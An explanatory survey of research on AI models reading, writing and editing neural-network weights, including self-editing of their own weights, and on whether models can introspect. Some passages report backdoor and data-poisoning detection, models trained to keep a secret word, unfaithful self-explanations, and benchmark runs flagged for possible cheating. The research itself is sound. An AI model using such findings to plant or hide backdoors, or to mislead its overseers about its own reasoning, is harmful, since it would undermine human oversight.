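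Astra worked out where things are on the board from about 17,000 numbers without a calculator, which is impressive. But predicting what a network will do also requires knowing the rules of the game, and Astra mostly got those wrong. The ability to read weights is new. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 answers right in the Turing team's reading tests.

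### Writing a network in one reply

Astra also wrote a network that plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The network has 600 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and 6 outputs. Each neuron adds a constant to its sum, and if we count these constants as weights, the total is

(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486.

Astra wrote all of them in a single reply without running anything. The network scored 517, against 25 for a network of the same shape that the MIT researchers had trained for 500 million steps. That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because other researchers have reached about 679 with a well-tuned version of the same training method, though perhaps under different conditions.

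In the Turing team's three attempts, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 on ordinary Breakout. The team also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra can't have been copying a network from memory.

Goworek and colleagues then asked several models to write the same kind of strategy as an ordinary Python program. These are the average Breakout scores:

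| Model | Released | Its program | Its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

Opus 5.5's average of 112 counts two runs as zero because they ended before it had written any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. Opus 5 could already write an excellent program in July, so the September models mainly added the ability to translate a program into weights.

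Astra's network looks like a translated program. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 first-layer neurons do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks. That layer's incoming weights are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its neurons act like on-off switches.

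The Turing team asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to turn this network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code, but the team told them not to run the network. The Python programs they wrote both chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. This meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard for understanding a network. GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded, although it can't write a strong Breakout network itself.

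A trained network is much harder to read. In the one that Goworek and colleagues examined for comparison, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Astra chose a job for each neuron before it chose any numbers, so a reader can work backwards from the numbers to the jobs. The reader can also ignore the connections in Astra's network whose weights are zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and never assigns jobs, so one neuron may do part of several jobs, as in superposition.

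It's also unclear how many tasks Astra could write a network for. The team asked it for one that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. Its networks got 49.6 per cent right on average, where guessing would get about 10. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7. Recognising digits is a good example of the skills that Lillicrap and Kording suspected don't compress into a short set of rules. Astra could describe a 9 roughly as a loop with a tail, but its networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

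### Repairing a language model

The MIT result that drew the most attention concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating the same fragments of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the fault to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016 per cent. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to the news article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). Scores also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 21 to 62.3 per cent on an instruction-following test.

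A common edit of this kind weakens whatever a weight matrix W contributes along a direction u:

W_new = W − α u uᵀ W,

where u has length 1 and α is the fraction to remove. Suppose the matrix would have produced the output (4, 3). If u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the edited matrix produces (2, 3) and leaves everything at right angles to u alone.

Astra did this with Python, practice problems and a budget of forward passes, not just by looking at numbers in a prompt. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Astra guessed at the cause of the loops and tested its guesses on the practice problems, much as a human researcher would.

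The edit mostly stopped the loops. Before it, only about 7 per cent of Qwen's answers finished, so its score would have been low however good its mathematics was. Afterwards about 67 per cent finished, and a score of 48.1 means that roughly 70 per cent of those were right, so Qwen must already have had the ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that rarely looped, it got no significant gain, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to remove. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other text-generation settings.

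AI systems can also edit a network's weights to improve its performance on a task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four leading models the weights of a language model about half the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B to edit. Each leading model got 16 examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, and could run the small model at most 50 times. Before editing, the small model scored almost nothing on these tasks unless its prompt included examples. After the edits that Claude Fable 5.1 finished, it averaged 88.5 per cent without examples in its prompt, about the same as after ordinary training on the same 16 examples.

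The editors usually succeeded by working out that examples in a prompt shift the model's activations in a particular direction. They measured that shift and wrote it into the weights, often behind a detector for the prompt's format. Nobody had told them about the shift, though most mentioned published research on it. The detector made the edits brittle. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 per cent, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 per cent. In another set of runs, the editors knew that four wordings would count towards the score, and accuracy across the four averaged 78 per cent, so much of the brittleness came from what the task had rewarded.

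An AI that can run a network as often as it likes might find a good edit by trial and error, so Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, counted every forward pass on a set of 42 tasks and allowed none on those that tested reading the weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 for reading and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. Repairs were harder, and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 on them. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.

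Some of the tasks were impossible because they required an edit to add knowledge the network had never learned. The editor had to distinguish these from tasks that were hard but possible, and the three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as random guessing. This would be a problem for an AI trying to improve itself, since it couldn't tell whether it lacked an ability or had one that was hidden.

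### Arithmetic and remembered datasets

An AI that correctly answers a question about a network may be relying more on memory than on the network's weights. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, without tools, and asked what images the network had been trained on.

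For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Opus 5.5 named the collection with at least 90 per cent confidence. It also noticed that the last layer separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are vehicles, from the other six, which are animals. This may not show understanding, because the standard order of the classes is public, and a model that had memorised it could name every output without knowing what any of them responds to.

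Ahmed therefore renumbered the outputs and moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network still did the same calculations and was just as accurate. The change would mislead someone who relied on the remembered list, but not someone who followed the signals from the pixels to the outputs. Opus 5.5 correctly found the split at 2, 4, 5 and 7, but it decided that the split matched the standard order it remembered and misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it took automobiles and trucks for deer and horses.

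The same thing happened with less famous images. One network classified satellite photographs with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Opus 5.5 said the network had learned from photographs of animals. Opus 5.5 found a feature for dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, which stands for trees, but called that output "frog". It also mistook all three networks trained on fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10 networks.

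Ahmed had stopped training one network after three steps, and Opus 5.5 worked out that it had taken about three. The network keeps a running average that starts at 1 and retains nine-tenths of its old value at each step, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 indicate about three steps.

It could also be misled by a small sample. In a network that told cats from dogs, it looked at 10 of the 78 neurons in the second-to-last layer and found that the evidence was strongest in the top row of the image and weakened towards the bottom. It concluded that the network was detecting heads and ears. When Ahmed checked all 78 neurons, the evidence was strongest in the second row and no longer weakened steadily towards the bottom.

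Ahmed ran most of these tests once, on one model, and he acknowledges that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be infeasible for any reader. The results are evidence against the idea that language models read weights fluently, as they read text, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that can write code. Ahmed points to a similar contrast in the MIT report, where Astra could tell which of two language models was sycophantic when it was able to inspect their attention patterns, but not from the weights alone.

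### Models trained to read weights

Astra and Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models, and a model trained to read weights might do better. In *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), researchers at Oxford trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights each. They converted each row of a weight matrix into a single token-like input, so the model didn't have to read the weights as digits.

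The first task was to calculate what a small network would output. The reader did no better than guessing for about 2,000 training steps, then learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations. But when it had to compute a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent, almost exactly what it would get by ignoring the block's weights and using only the input. When Kabra and colleagues split the calculation into five forward passes, with ordinary code doing the steps in between, accuracy on new networks reached 99 per cent. The reader could get the information out of the weights but couldn't chain the operations together in a single forward pass.

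The researchers also trained a reader to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They trained it only on networks with harmless faults, such as neurons that never fire. Given one clean network and one with a standard backdoor, it rated the second more suspicious 93 per cent of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to escape detection, the figure was 81 per cent.

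Even 93 per cent might not be enough in practice. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, the reader would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Kabra and colleagues also say that it picks up statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism.

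The Turing team tried something similar on language models with 190 million weights. They poisoned one model in a pair so that it would write gibberish after a certain keyword, then asked Astra to identify the poisoned model by reading the files without running code. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the model had been poisoned throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had been poisoned only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17 per cent of the time.

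Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned model did. In the ten successful runs, it relied on a few rarely used tokens that had clearly been trained in one model and looked untrained in the other. This difference was real, but Astra took those tokens for the trigger, and they had probably come from the gibberish.

### What reading a trillion weights would take

All the networks that models have read as plain text are tiny compared with the models doing the reading. Suppose that one weight takes five tokens, which is a reasonable guess for a number such as −0.083 and the space after it. The Breakout network then takes about 100,000 tokens, and one of Ahmed's image classifiers about 625,000. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, which come to

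1.05 × 10^12 × 5 = 5.25 × 10^12 tokens.

This would fill more than five million prompts of a million tokens each. At a minute per prompt, one copy of a model would need about ten years, and a thousand copies would need less than four days. Splitting up the weights is a bigger problem than time, because each prompt would hold only 200,000 weights and an explanation may depend on connections between weights in thousands of different prompts. Feeding in whole rows, as Kabra and colleagues did, saves tokens, but they expect even this to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

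A model can avoid most of the work of reading another network's weights by writing a program that opens the file, measures every matrix and returns a ten-line summary. The model then reads only the summary, but someone still has to decide what to measure and what the result means.

The numbers in the middle of a network have no fixed meaning of their own. Suppose that one matrix W₁ acts on an input x and a second matrix W₂ acts on the result. Choose any rotation R, and let Rᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Then

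(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

Almost every number in both matrices has changed, but the output is the same. Marasini and colleagues scramble their test networks this way, where the architecture allows it, so that models can't rely on remembered positions. The first and last layers are easier to interpret because their inputs and outputs stand for squares on a board, pixels or words. This may be why both Astra and Opus 5.5 did best on those layers.

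Code can trace a signal through a network's middle layers if somebody knows what to look for. In one MIT experiment, Astra multiplied certain weight matrices together to find the parts of a small language model that copy earlier text. Human researchers had published this method years earlier, and the MIT team hadn't mentioned it. Knowing the literature helped Astra a lot here, but no published method exists for most of what a large model does.

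### Models given their own weights

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's weights, so the MIT and Turing teams could test Astra only on other networks. Researchers with open models can test a model on its own weights, and three papers from November 2026 describe systems that edit themselves.

Two of these systems rely heavily on selection. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model sees the names and shapes of the 318 blocks of weights it may change, but not the values in them. It proposes edits, and the system keeps those that raise its score on test questions. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the current model writes a program that generates a change to the model's weights. If the change helps on questions the model never sees, the edited model writes the next program. Selection can work without understanding, so an improvement found this way would be weak evidence of self-understanding.

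*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a file of its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. The model could write Python and use up to 20 forward passes, some of which could let it read its own activations, but it couldn't train. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the first eight sessions of this kind, it withdrew its edit after a test. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

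Again, the fault was largely that the model didn't finish its answers. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. To fix this, the model had to find and weaken activations connected with running on, which didn't require it to know how it does mathematics.

The three smaller models from the same family all failed. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion undid everything it tried, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. This fits the idea that self-repair needs a certain level of general ability, but the evidence comes from only four models and very few sessions.

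Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise. The copy could then solve none of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and wrote new values for it, which raised the copy's score to 33 per cent. The same repair restored 83 per cent of the original accuracy on tasks with images, which the model hadn't used when working out the repair. The noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal values, so a short program could probably have found the damage, but choosing replacement values that worked was harder.

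In all of this work, the model studies the network from the outside, even though the network is its own. To test whether the 27-billion-weight model benefited from examining its own network, researchers could give its weights to a different model of equal ability and compare the two models' edits.

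## Whether models can explain their own behaviour

When asked, a language model can give an account of how it reached an answer without access to the file of its weights. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such account with a trace of what the model had computed. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

The attribution graph for the answer showed two paths running at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the rough estimate and the last digit give the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

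When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school. By its account, 6 and 9 made 15, so it carried a 1 to the tens column, where 3, 5 and the carried 1 made 9. The arithmetic is right, but when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Anyone who believed the explanation would look for faults in the wrong place. If the model had answered 85, for example, they would suspect a forgotten carry, but the cause might be a rough estimate that came out below 90.

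The model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Gradient descent produced the two paths the model uses to add because they helped it get sums right. The model's explanations mention carrying because gradient descent also trained it to imitate what people write about sums. The loss never compared the explanations with the paths. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, too, often explain their choices by citing plausible causes.

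The example shows that a fluent and mathematically correct explanation is poor evidence that the model had access to its own arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the model had no such access, because the model may have taken the question as a request to show a valid method, which is what a teacher usually wants.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also works in text that doesn't mention a sum. It helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

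Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method like turning a clock hand. On a dial marked 0 to 9, turning the hand 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more takes it through one full turn and 5 more marks, so it stops at 5. This gives the last digit of 36 + 59 without any carrying.

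### Comparing a model with an informed outsider

Felix Binder and colleagues designed a test of privileged access in 2024. They recorded how one model behaved in many situations and trained it to predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the same records to predict the first model's behaviour, and compared the two models' predictions for new situations. If the first model does better, it has information about itself that wasn't in the records.

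The first model did better on simple behaviours, and it still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed how it behaved. They couldn't get the same result on more complex tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the advantage could come from a model simulating its own response and then describing it. A person can tell whether she would choose tea or coffee by imagining the offer. This is a real form of privileged access, but it gives her no information about how her brain makes the choice.

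Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) tested whether models can introspect about their knowledge of language. Researchers can learn which of two sentences a model prefers by comparing the probabilities it gives them or by asking it which one is grammatical. If the model introspects, its answers should agree with its own probabilities better than with those of a very similar model. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no sign of this across 21 open models.

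A related dispute concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the program that runs it chooses the token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the odds in favour of the first are about 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) had a model write a short text and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They suggested that a correct judgement of this kind could count as a minimal form of introspection.

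Song and colleagues, whose stricter definition of introspection was discussed earlier, replied that the model was only reading its own text, which anyone else could do. When they asked models to write a wild sentence, the models tended to report a high temperature whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. This seems a decisive objection to the temperature example, because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores. Nothing inside the network represents the setting unless the prompt mentions it or the model infers it from the words already chosen.

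Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found better evidence of self-knowledge. They trained models to make choices, for instance between homes, using randomly generated weights for features such as quiet surroundings or natural light. The models saw example choices but not the weights, yet they could report the weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, as Singh and colleagues note, that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened. Either way, the models reported how much each feature mattered, as a person might after choosing a home, but not how it influenced the choice.

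### Three later studies that seem to conflict

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model trained to explain its own behaviour did clearly better than a different model trained to explain it. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers asked it whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although its answer changed in about half. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, was trained on the same examples and predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1 per cent of the time.

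Qwen3-8B also did better than Llama on a task about Qwen3-8B's internal workings. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". An explainer model had to predict whether this would change the answer and what the answer would be. After training, Qwen3-8B was right about itself 64.0 per cent of the time, against 54.1 per cent for Llama. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 5.0 per cent of the time.

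Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give without special training. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and each model explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed how it would answer a similar question that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

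gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, the gain is 8 of the 30 points still available, or about 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

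In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of ordinary behaviour and found no privileged access. In one example, a function called randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that it returned 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named max and min. When the researchers renamed them a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names evidently caused most of the mistakes.

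The researchers turned thousands of findings like this into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples per training run. On new questions, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Training still taught the models something about themselves. In one test, a user stated an opinion before asking for a verdict on someone's conduct. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that its verdict would be different without the opinion. After training, it said so in 82 per cent of the cases where this was true and 9 per cent of those where it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation, said the same of Qwen's verdicts in 67 and 12 per cent of these cases, so an outsider could infer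 much of this from the text.

### What might reconcile them

The outsiders in these studies had different amounts of information. Mayne and colleagues used outside models that happened to agree with the first model on one question, but hadn't trained them on its other answers. A model that diagnoses heart disease mainly from age will probably mention age in its explanation, while another model may reach the same diagnosis from the type of chest pain. The first model's explanation is then more useful, but an outsider trained on enough of its diagnoses might also learn how much age matters. Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider that chance in their two-way comparison, and found no advantage for self-explanation.

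That doesn't explain the result with hints, where Li and colleagues trained both models on the same examples. The two studies may differ because of the length of the behaviour the model has to predict. Qwen3-8B can work out how it would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which takes a single token. Llama would need information about how Qwen answers questions on thousands of facts. The responses in the other study are longer, and a model can't simulate several paragraphs of its own text while producing a single "yes" or "no", so being the same model helps much less.

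This would also fit Binder and colleagues' success with simple behaviours and failure with complex ones. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access when they tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on a task with hints, which counts against this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may just be fragile, or that a model must learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information, which would take more examples when the questions are varied. Researchers could test the explanation based on length by asking the same varied questions about one-word responses.

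### Turning activations into text

Researchers can train a model to describe the contents of an activation in words, instead of asking a model about its behaviour. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations included in its input. A researcher might take an activation from a model trained to hide a secret word and ask the oracle what the model is thinking about. Oracles have helped researchers uncover such secrets.

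Oracle training needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem with two models that both begin as copies of the one under study. One copy writes a description of an activation. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt version, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, h. The researchers score the result by

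1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from h̄ and the rebuilt ones have an average squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another test, a description of the model's state partway through a rhyming couplet mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and shifted the model's activations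 in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit".

The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. The training method makes such errors likely because it rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true. If the wrong king still indicates the right dynasty, the rebuilt activation may be nearly as good.

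Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. But the copy of Claude that writes the descriptions is a separate model by the end of training, and someone has to give it the activations, so a closely related model is studying Claude from the outside.

Reading a model's activations also doesn't seem to help much in predicting its ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B. From the conversation alone, it ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4 per cent of the time. It scored 81.0 per cent with an activation oracle, 80.8 with a natural-language autoencoder and 81.2 with a sparse autoencoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 79.3 to 65.4 per cent with the natural-language autoencoder.

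The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The activations may not contain enough information to identify causes, in which case someone would also have to study the weights. Or they may contain it in a form that the tools don't detect.

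### The advantage of a shared format

A model may explain its own features well because it already uses the same format, not because it has special access to its own workings. Two networks can represent the same concept with completely different numbers. Li and colleagues trained models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B by inserting each feature into their input as if it were a word. A model that represents concepts in the same directions as Llama can interpret the feature immediately, while other models must first learn how Llama's directions correspond to their own.

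The researchers measured how similar each explainer's activations were to the target's on the same text. They also scored the explainers' descriptions of features and of whole activations, each out of 100. They compared the feature descriptions with existing labels, and tested how well the activation descriptions predicted when the model would be active in that direction.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target | Features | Whole activations |
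|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a fitted translator | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The predecessor did as well as the target itself, so similar models share the advantage. The result for Llama-3.1-70B also supports the objection. Without a translator fitted in advance to match the two models' activations, it scored only 63.9 on features and 12.6 on whole activations, despite being almost nine times the size of the target. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its chat version scored 57.1 on features and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, presumably because the chat version was better at writing explanations.

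The objection doesn't apply to the task with hints, which involved no activations. Even where it does apply, the advantage can still be useful. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached between 24 and 66 per cent of its own. An AI labelling its own features might therefore need far fewer examples than another model would. But human researchers can get the same benefit by training a copy of the AI, so the advantage wouldn't be privileged by Song and colleagues' definition.

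A cleaner test would use a rotation-scrambled copy of the target, like the test networks in *WeightBench*. The copy would have the same knowledge and dispositions as the original. If it began no better than an unrelated model at describing the original's features, the advantage would come from the format.

### Dispositions and mechanisms

Models' best self-reports are mostly about their dispositions, such as which option they would choose, how much a feature of a home matters to them, or whether a hint would sway them. When trained and given activations, they can also say what some of their internal features represent. Neither ability amounts to knowing how the features combine to produce an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could have known that it was good at adding two-digit numbers, and even labelled the feature for a sum near 92, without knowing that it combined a rough estimate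 with a last digit.

The task with Paris and Rome comes closest to testing knowledge of mechanism, because the model has to predict what happens when someone changes part of the computation. But a model could learn to predict these effects without understanding what causes them, just as a mechanic can learn which broken parts stop an engine without understanding combustion. Qwen3-8B also learned to make its predictions from experiments that people had run on it, and more than a third of those predictions were still wrong.

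People's experiments don't strictly limit what a model can learn this way, because it can generalise from imperfect results and correct some of their errors. For example, one feature of Llama-3.1-8B responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its existing label linked it to computational processes. The explainer that Li and colleagues trained on such labels correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts.

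Greater ability doesn't reliably make explanations more informative, at least in current models. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size among six Qwen models, but found no clear trend among the leading companies' closed models. These models had no special training in explaining themselves, and a more capable model might still learn faster from such training.

None of these studies trained a model to describe whole circuits. Researchers could train one on descriptions of circuits they had already traced, leaving out addition, and then ask it how it adds 36 and 59. If it described the two paths, and a similar model with the same training couldn't, that would be much better evidence that a model can know its own mechanism.

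## Whether models can detect their own internal states

Researchers can check a model's report about its own activations only if they know what the activations contain, and they usually don't. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by adding a known concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed anything. He first published the experiments in October 2025.

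### Injecting a concept

The method, called concept injection, begins by finding a pattern of activations that represents a word. For "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He did the same with other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever the prompts have in common. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he then added the pattern to the same layer while the model answered:

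h_new = h + α × v,

where h is the list of activations, v is the pattern for the word and α is the strength. If "bread" gives activations of (5, 2) and the other words average (1, 2), then v is (4, 0). At strength 2, activations of (3, 7) become (11, 7).

The model passed a trial only if it said it had detected something and named the right concept. It had to report the detection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

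The model failed most trials. It often did not detect a weakly injected concept, and a strongly injected one could dominate its answer, so that it described a speck of dust instead of saying that it had detected the concept of dust. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

The yes-or-no question matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". If it were only asked what it was thinking about, it could answer correctly without having noticed anything. To report an injection, it has to respond to something about its state besides the topic. Lindsey also checked that the same injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. When he let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still passed the test 18 per cent of the time, so it probably wasn't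 claiming a detection just to bring up the word.

Opus 4.1 did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. The model also described injected thoughts as intense or intrusive, but Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up.

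### Intentions and control

A second experiment tested whether models can tell their own words from words that someone else has inserted into their responses. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word as its answer. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called the answer an accident. But if he had injected the same word while the model read the sentence, it more often claimed to have meant it.

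Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the right word after the answer. So the model was using its earlier activations, not just judging whether the word suited the sentence. In Lindsey's examples, it also invented a reason for having thought of the word, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made.

This effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and did not appear at the layer that worked best for detecting injections. Models may therefore detect their internal states through several narrow mechanisms instead of one general one.

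Models also have some control over their activations. Lindsey asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. The match was stronger when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, though most models still represented it somewhat even then. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. He points out that this control may not require introspection, since a network could represent a word more strongly without detecting that it was doing so.

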